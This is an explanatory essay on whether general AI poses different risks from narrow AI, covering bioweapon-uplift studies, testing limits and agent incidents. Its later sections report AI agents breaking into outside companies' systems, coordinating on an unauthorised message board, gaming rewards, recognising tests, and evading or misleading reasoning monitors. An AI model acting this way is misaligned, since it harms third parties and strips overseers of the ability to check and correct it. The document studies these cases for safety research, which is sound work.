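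The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 shows what can happen when narrow programs act without human approval. According to the American market regulators' report that September, an investment fund used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. The fund set the program to match 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and resold them rapidly to one another, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9% from the previous day's close before recovering most of the loss within the hour.

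The trading programs involved in the 2010 flash crash needed no general abilities or hidden aims. Each did roughly what its owner had set it to do, though economists still dispute how much one mutual fund's selling program contributed. The crash is good evidence that narrow systems can cause sudden, widespread harm. It is weak evidence that they can cause a permanent catastrophe, because the harm was limited. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped to stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

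Transformer's other examples include lost work for translators and the flattering behaviour of GPT-4o. Large language models are general-purpose AI, even when the harm involves only one of their abilities. The examples therefore show that serious harm can occur before AGI, but they don't show that generality is irrelevant. The essay also accepts that loss of control depends on AGI, and says that AGI poses "unique and terrifying risks of its own".

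### Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

The engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether very advanced AI has to take the form of a general agent. His 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a future of "Comprehensive AI Services". AI research consists of many tasks, such as writing code, choosing data and running tests, and developers can automate them one at a time. Each step makes it quicker to build further specialised services. Eventually there are services for every task, including developing new services.

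Suppose a city wants a bridge. One service proposes designs, another calculates the loads, a third estimates the cost, and the city's engineers choose a design. Each service finishes a limited job with limited resources. Together they might do everything people expect of an AGI, but no single system would have a long-term plan that a shutdown could interrupt. In Drexler's scenario, even recursive self-improvement is possible without a system that has such a plan.

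Building AI as a collection of services instead of one agent would remove much of the reason to fear loss of control, but people could still misuse the services. Someone who wanted a weapon could order its parts from several services, none of which would have information about the whole weapon. Customers may also prefer one agent that manages a project to several services they have to coordinate themselves.

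Since 2019, developers have mostly trained one general model and then adapted it to particular uses. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no additional training. The two differ only in which questions they answer and who may use them. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Rosalind refused 9.4% of questions, while Astra refused 29.2%.

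Drexler could reply that limiting a system's task and users is what makes it a service. But a user who got past the limits on GPT-Rosalind-6 would have a frontier general-purpose model, whereas AlphaFold has no wider abilities to gain access to.

### Specialised models in chemistry and biology

The best-known evidence that a narrow system can help with mass-casualty weapons comes from drug discovery. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) that software designed to find medicines could also propose poisons. Within hours it produced tens of thousands of candidate molecules, including a known nerve agent and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as toxic. The team did not make any of them, so the study does not show how many predictions were right.

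Biologists have similar tools. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the term "biological AI tools" for models that do jobs such as predicting protein structures or designing molecules. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models trained on genomes to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs infected and killed *E. coli*, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The article adds that a fairly small model can do this kind of work if its training data are good enough, so the most dangerous biological model need not be the largest.

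These results strongly support the view that one dangerous ability can be enough to make an AI system dangerous, at least when the user is an expert. The user still has to recognise a good design, obtain materials and carry out the laboratory work. An amateur would have little idea what to do with the molecules or sequences the tool lists.

People who think generality matters reply that a general-purpose model can help with the rest of the project by explaining the science, planning the work and suggesting what went wrong when an experiment fails. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* reports OpenAI's warning that its models could help people with "minimal expertise" recreate known biological threats, as well as assisting skilled people. A general model might also supply the narrow tool. AISI has built a test of whether coding agents can recreate specialised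 biological tools that their developers have only partly published. If agents can do this reliably, keeping such tools private will offer less protection.

Some evidence suggests that violent groups already misuse general-purpose chatbots. In July 2026, University of Cambridge researchers reported that militants of Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The group used them for propaganda and to design explosive devices, though conventional explosives are much easier to make than a biological weapon.

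### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the claim about non-experts directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved a dangerous virus.

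The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A difference that small could easily arise by chance (P = 0.759).

Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, a moderate disadvantage, to 2.62.

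As the weeks passed, participants with models came to find them less helpful than they had in the second week, while those without models grew more confident that a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like.

The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned it that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the central tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. The trial was also simpler than a real project, because participants did not have to equip a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one continuous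 piece of work.

The reason the models helped so little is also disputed. Many people took the result as a sign that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and can't easily learn from text. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a paper for the research groups SecureBio and RAND, re-examines the transcripts and notebooks. It concentrates on one task that began with an analysis on a computer, where a language model should be most useful. The original coding suggested that 56 participants with models had chosen suitable materials and that only 12 of them completed the task. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could work. The success rate in the practical part may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original figures.

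Bad advice from the models therefore explains part of the result. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. This makes a larger effect more likely in a new trial, though better answers don't guarantee better lab work. SecureBio researchers Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak protection against biological misuse, because the simplest routes to it require only basic laboratory skills.

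### Reports on newer models

Developers have reported stronger effects on planning than on laboratory work. Anthropic's laboratory experiment in 2024 found no evidence that Claude improved people's performance. In a later test, which measured only written plans, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used Claude 4 models without the normal safeguards scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those with only the internet, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). Anthropic then added protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training acquire such weapons.

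OpenAI has since tested how much laboratory work a model can manage alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory, and the model had to run the equipment and recover from mistakes without further help. OpenAI says it has not yet decided what result would be worrying. It also asked two experts in pandemic science to test whether a version without safeguards would suggest new biological threats in response to simple, open-ended requests. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats.

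SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no clear jump in biological capability. The evidence since the trial suggests that frontier models have become better advisers, but it doesn't yet show that they turn novices into competent biologists. No published trial has repeated the laboratory experiment with 2026 models.

An AI agent that ran a biological weapons project on its own initiative would pose a different danger, but Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an agent starting such a project or obtaining materials for one. For now, the risk from both specialised and general models is misuse. Whether or not a model is called AGI, specialised tools mainly increase what experts can do, while general-purpose models may let more people do the same work.

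### The critique from present harms

Critics of the industry argue that AI companies benefit when people discuss AI in terms of AGI. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both make the technology seem more powerful than it is, which helps to sell it and makes its ordinary failures seem minor. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that companies use the promise of AGI to excuse the harm they cause today and to resist regulation.

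*AGI Hype*, a post on an online forum, argues that companies that want to avoid regulation might encourage lawmakers to concentrate on AGI. If AGI never arrives, rules written for it leave companies free to profit from narrow AI with few restrictions. If it does arrive, nobody can predict how any rules would affect the companies. The argument assumes that attention to one kind of rule weakens rules of the other kind. A legislature can regulate both, although its time and expertise are limited. The post accepts that nobody can prove what executives intend.

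The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the goal of building AGI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace that goal to a group of movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, whose roots they find in twentieth-century eugenics. An idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true or dangerous, but they also argue that a system meant to do everything is hard to test. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) reports Gebru and Torres's point that this is hard if developers advertise a system as a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment". Without a defined purpose, testers don't know which conditions are standard.

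Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a related idea they call "generality debt". Developers who describe a system as general can postpone deciding what it is for, whom it should serve and how to tell whether it works, but this work becomes harder later. They find at least eight meanings of generality in machine learning, from the variety of tasks a system performs to the variety of data it accepts, and say most papers that rely on the term never define it. They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and let the people affected by AI help choose them.

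### A benefits model and a chatbot

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how much harm a narrow system can contribute to. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with high scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model counted a lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and that officials received no explanation of the scores. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments, which pushed many families into debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

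The model was only one cause of the harm. Under strict rules, a family could lose its entire benefit over a small paperwork mistake, and officials ignored complaints for years. A fairer model might still have sent some families into the same harsh system. But the case supports the critics' main point. A simple scoring model did serious damage because the state acted on its output, and a debate about AGI would not have protected the parents.

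GPT-4o is a more ambiguous case. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model too agreeable. Transformer says the model's emotional influence on users may have played a significant part in several suicides. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to their son's death. OpenAI denies responsibility. The cause of any one death is hard to establish, so the withdrawn update is firmer evidence of a fault in the model than the deaths are.

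The critics would stress that this harm happened without AGI. But generality contributed to it more than their argument suggests. People used the same chatbot for homework, for advice and as a confidant, although OpenAI had not designed it as a counsellor, and a benefits model could not have come to be used that way.

### Experiments on the distraction claim

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* responds to that editorial. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk reduces concern about present harm. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly in the United States and some in the United Kingdom.

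Participants in one group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The second experiment split this question into how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The third asked about capability, likelihood and impact. If headlines about extinction distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate these harms lower than the control group does.

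| What participants rated | Experiment | Effect of existential-risk headlines | P value, adjusted for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale 1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (scale 1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm (scale 1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
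| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (scale 1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The existential headlines made people more worried about existential harm, but mostly did not make them less worried about immediate harm. One result from the second experiment suggests that they distracted people from immediate harm, because their readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That effect narrowly missed significance after adjustment and disappeared in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group of the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

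The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that frightened readers forget about bias and job losses. They provide less evidence about the version that Bender, Hanna and AI Now care about most, that talk of AGI affects research grants, parliamentary time or the choice of experts who advise ministers. Hoes and Gilardi measured the opinions of paid volunteers just after they had read a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and treats the effect on institutions as an open question. Answering it would require something like a comparison of budgets and legislative agendas over several years.

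Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy organisations, conclude that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, companies that wanted to distract the public would do better to choose a subject other than extinction, though investors and ministers may respond differently.

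Critics who emphasise present harms differ in how far they accept that AGI could be dangerous. A House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, but it accepted that catastrophic risks "cannot be ruled out", according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. *AGI Hype* agrees that governments should not dismiss the risks of AGI and asks only that they rely on independent research as well as company statements. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mainly criticise AGI as a research goal and do not argue that it would be safe. Bender and Hanna concede the least, because they think the systems that prompted the warnings are nowhere near what the warnings describe.

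If nobody can properly test a system that has no defined purpose, as Gebru and Torres argue, then generality is itself a source of danger. They expect that danger to come from companies selling products that nobody has shown to work, and today's general-purpose models would already pose it.

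## Whether safety methods for narrow systems work on general ones

Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can test a system without a defined purpose. When a system has one, engineers can test it and estimate how rarely it fails. People who expect new kinds of risk from AGI think this method stops working once a system is general. Kapoor and Narayanan are less worried because they rely on limits outside the system, such as spending caps. The experiments on this question all use today's general-purpose models, not AGI.

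### Testing a narrow system

Suppose a bank wants a program that reads the amounts on cheques. Engineers define its function as taking an image of a cheque and returning the amount. They set its operating conditions, such as the bank's own cheque forms, one currency and a minimum scan quality, and make the program reject everything else. Then they run it on a random sample of real cheques that meet those conditions and count the wrong amounts. Errors are easy to recognise because a clerk can read the cheques.

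The size of the sample depends on how rare failures have to be. Let p be the failure rate the bank wants to rule out and n the number of cheques in the test. A program that fails at rate p reads any one cheque correctly with probability 1 − p. If failures are independent of one another, it reads all n correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers want a program that bad to pass no more than 5% of the time, so they need

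(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so n is about 3/p. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in 10,000, the bank needs about 30,000 cheques without a mistake. If the program misreads one, the bank needs about 47,000 in total with no second mistake. To show with the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million, it needs about three million cheques without a mistake.

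These figures hold only if the test cheques resemble the ones customers will write, and if the program treats a test cheque like any other. Narrow systems sometimes fail one of these conditions. Epic's sepsis tool did much worse in hospitals than in the company's own tests. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen's engineers had written software that detected emissions tests and made its diesel cars run cleaner during them than on the road. In both cases, though, outsiders could discover the problem by repeating the measurement under real conditions, because everyone agreed on what to measure.

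### Training that spreads beyond its task

A general agent has no fixed set of tasks for testers to sample. A shop might test its customer-service agent on 30,000 refund requests, but a customer can also ask it for legal advice or a computer program. The shop can block such requests, which makes the agent more like a narrow system. But the shop still can't assume that training the model on one kind of task doesn't affect its behaviour on another.

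In *Emergent Misalignment*, a paper later published in *Nature*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and receives code with a security flaw, without any warning. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave people, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a class on security. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the model seems to have learned something broader from the apparent deceit.

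Others have reproduced the effect with different models and data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adjusting the model's internal activity in the direction of honesty only partly reversed the rise in misaligned answers, bringing the rate down to between 21% and 24%.

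Retraining a cheque reader on a new cheque design can also make it worse at reading the old one. But it can't start giving dangerous financial advice, so engineers know what to retest. After training a general model on a narrow task, they would have to retest everything.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect spreads unevenly across questions. They could partly predict which answers would go wrong from the model's internal activity before the narrow training, which might eventually help testers decide where to look. Researchers produced the effect by choosing harmful training data, but a company could train on bad examples by accident if its training tasks reward cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on such tasks. In a simulated cybersecurity exercise, the variant attacked an outside company's systems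 in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models tested did so.

### Tests that do not match real use

Developers usually test a model on prompts chosen for being difficult or dangerous. Because these prompts are not a random sample of what users ask, the tests can show that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen, and the 3/p calculation does not apply to them.

OpenAI has tried to restore something like random sampling. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They had the new model write the next reply in each and used another model to count several kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the new model's release, they made the same count on its real conversations. The study covered about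 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

The method correctly predicted whether the rate of a type of forbidden content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were correct in 7 of the 13. For GPT-5.4, though, the method's forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

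Most of the large errors came from simulated software tools that did not behave like the real ones. Changes in what users asked about mattered much less. This is encouraging because better engineering can improve a simulation. But the main forecasts covered ordinary ChatGPT conversations and left out OpenAI's coding product. Agents use tools far more than chatbots do, so forecasts of their behavior depend more on the simulated tools, the weakest part of the method.

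Unrepresentative tests can miss serious misconduct. In 2026, several Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not warned it of misconduct this severe. It had never tested its models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. Anthropic has since added such tests, but it says, including to investors, that designing representative ones is an open research problem.

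### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, breaks the remaining assumption. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but a general model learns what tests look like from its training text.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

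The experiment measures what models can do when asked directly, not whether they consider the question unprompted or change their behaviour because of the answer. The real records came from public collections, which may be easier or harder to recognise than a company's private traffic. Li and colleagues also found that ratings varied with the model that had written the record, regardless of the judge, and they could only partly correct for this.

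In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test of alignment, and that such reasoning affected how often it misbehaved. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), writing on OpenAI's alignment blog, traced these remarks to an early stage of training that rewarded ability and included no alignment tasks. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Li and colleagues note that Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

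Models may recognise tests more often than their answers show. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open models and found that each model's internal activity could be used to tell test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers contained one. The test prompts differed from the real ones in subject and style, so the signal may partly reflect those differences. The models were also much smaller than frontier models.

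Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests and always behaves well in those. If a developer runs 30,000 trials without a failure, only 6,000 of them are evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. By the 3/p rule, the developer can rule out a failure rate of one in 2,000, not one in 10,000. The developer also can't tell which 6,000 trials those are. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside tester declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

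Awareness of being tested may also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulated cybersecurity exercises, its newest models took seriously harmful actions only after writing that the environment was fake. They were right, so the tests may overstate how harmfully they would act in reality. But in the actual break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was acting on the real internet. A model that assumes its actions in a test are harmless is dangerous if it wrongly believes it is being tested.

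### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

Developers have a safeguard for general models that they don't have for a cheque reader. Many general models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a second model can check it for signs of misconduct. This could make up for some of the weakness of tests, because the second model can also check the reasoning during real use.

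In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitoring a model's written reasoning had become a less reliable safeguard. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when they asked it to carry out sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the model's system card called this a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its reasoning.

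Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra has this ability but not that it uses it unasked. OpenAI also found that Astra was better aligned than Sol, with about half as many warnings for more serious misconduct in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. If those warnings depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, the improvement may be smaller than it looks. A model can become better behaved and harder to check at the same time, and Astra may be an example.

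Design choices could make the problem worse. Astra uses a "looped" design, in which the network passes information through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation without writing out its steps. The safety experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

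Even legible reasoning can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about 50%. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the attack as permitted. In the incident involving Anthropic's internal research model, however, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model had not described it. Developers therefore need both checks that read the model's reasoning and checks that look only at its actions.

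### Written rules and good behaviour that spreads

Developers can also improve the safety of general systems in ways that are not possible with narrow ones. For example, an operator can tell a general model in one sentence not to process cheques over a certain amount, whereas an engineer would have to change a cheque reader's program to add the same limit.

Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the original record, it engaged with the real company's system about 69% of the time. With further evidence that the company was real, the rate was 67%. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read without changing anything. A firm note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

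The result is impressive, but the rule can only help if someone thinks to write it. The people who wrote the original instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits because they assumed the exercise was sealed. The effect also varied between models. Mythos 5 barely changed its behavior when given stronger hints that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

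Good behaviour can spread beyond its training task, as bad behaviour does. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on a wider range of tasks that reward a model for respecting boundaries, for example by accepting that a task is impossible. It then scored the model's tendency to explain away evidence that it should stop, from 1 to 10, with lower scores being better. This version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the earlier version that both were trained from. Anthropic did not track this tendency closely during training, so the improvement was probably a side effect.

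AI systems can now do some safety research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, gave teams of five Claude agents up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten faults in a small open model. The faults included deception, flattery, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents proposed training methods, tried them and saw how each scored on three to five benchmarks. They never saw the test questions, and they had no access to an additional benchmark.

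The agents reduced all ten faults without a significant loss of general ability. The top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the methods the team selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score on deception and a perfect one, while the best human idea closed 20%. If a model answered honestly 60% of the time, closing 85% of the gap would raise that to 94%.

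The comparison with people is uneven because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A bigger limitation is that every fault studied already had several good benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. Anthropic had no benchmark for the conditions behind its cybersecurity incidents until after the incidents. Automated research can reduce faults that people know how to measure, but developers still have to find the others.

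### Safety as a property of the whole deployment

Safety engineers have long argued that a component's safety can't be judged in isolation. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes safety engineering as the study of engineered systems together with the environments in which people build and use them. Engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and reduce the total risk. On this view, a language model has no failure rate of its own. The same model poses different hazards when it drafts letters than when it can make payments, because its tools, permissions and supervision are different.

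Anthropic's incidents support this view. The company believes none of them would have occurred if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and disconnecting a computer works the same way whatever software it runs. Kapoor and Narayanan's payment caps and approved accounts are similar safeguards. Such safeguards let a developer run a general model under something like a narrow system's operating conditions.

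Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to defining the whole field of AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, since that would exclude philosophical work and some proposals for regulation. Their objection concerns the scope of the field and doesn't challenge the engineering methods. A more practical difficulty is that the model is part of the deployment, so its behaviour can affect whether other safeguards hold. A faulty cheque reader will not explore the network it runs on, but an agent looking for a solution may find a connection that somebody forgot to close. Anthropic's outer layer failed because of a simple configuration error, and safety then depended on the model's own behaviour.

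Extra safeguards help more in some cases than in others, and people have to set them up correctly for each use. Anthropic estimated that a filter in its coding product, which checks each action before the agent carries it out, would have blocked 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident and 55% in the Opus 4.7 incident, but only 7% in the one involving its internal research model. Anthropic thinks the filter would have prevented harm in the Opus case, because the model generally stopped its attack after a block. The 7% figure may be low because the filter was instructed not to block legitimate cybersecurity exercises.

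### What carries over

Isolation, limited permissions, spending caps and human approval for irreversible actions carry over best to general systems, because they do not depend on predicting the model's behaviour. They need more careful engineering for general systems than for narrow ones. They also become weaker each time a company gives an agent wider access to make it more useful, which the commercial pressure towards general agents encourages.

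Statistical testing works for general models to the extent that the developer narrows their use. A bank that only lets a general model read cheques can still test it on a sample of 30,000 cheques. For a general assistant, sampling past conversations gives useful estimates of common faults, but much weaker evidence about new uses and long tasks with tools. Tests made of obviously artificial scenarios lose the most value as models get better at recognising them. Reading a model's reasoning is still worthwhile, but finding nothing wrong in it is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was a year ago.

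This supports the claim that general-purpose models need different safety methods from narrow AI. Whether AGI would need different methods again depends on a trend that researchers have only begun to measure. The most informative evidence would come from publicly forecasting, before each release, how often agents with real tools will misbehave, and having an independent body check the forecasts against actual use. If the forecast errors stayed small over several generations of more capable models, and the audits missed no serious faults, sampling would have continued to work as models became more general. If the errors grew with capability, that would support the view that present methods will fail on AGI. Evidence that frontier models behave much worse when researchers suppress their recognition of tests would also support that view.

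Williams and colleagues aimed to detect any new fault that affects at least about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, which gives an idea of how rare a fault such forecasts could catch. By the 3/p rule, finding no such fault in about 100,000 conversations would rule out one that common. Ruling out a disaster that one conversation in ten million might cause would require 30 million trials without one, and the result would hold only if the model behaved the same way in all of them.

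## What AI agents have done against their instructions

In 2026, AI agents exceeded their instructions often enough for people to notice, unlike the one-in-ten-million failures that testing cannot easily rule out. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations, and agents that reportedly ran on a Google model tried to. These cases bear on the second disagreement between the main views, over whether capable agents pursue aims that their operators did not set or approve. Investigators recorded much of what the agents did but had to infer the agents' motives from their written reasoning, which may be incomplete. All the agents ran on general-purpose models, none of which is agreed to be AGI.

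### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a target program and had to obtain a secret piece of text, called a flag, using only one specified flaw in that program. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but between 11 and 13 July hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

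Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had informed law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that the agents had run code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI said that the breach did not affect customer data or interrupt the service.

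OpenAI had missed several earlier signs of trouble, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents knocked out one of the company's internal systems. OpenAI paused some of its tests, wiped the messages agents had been leaving for one another there, and restarted on 7 July. By the next day, agents were exchanging messages again.

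OpenAI later let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work in its offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. An unreleased research model ran about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But of the 533 active on it while the attack was growing, more than 90% took part.

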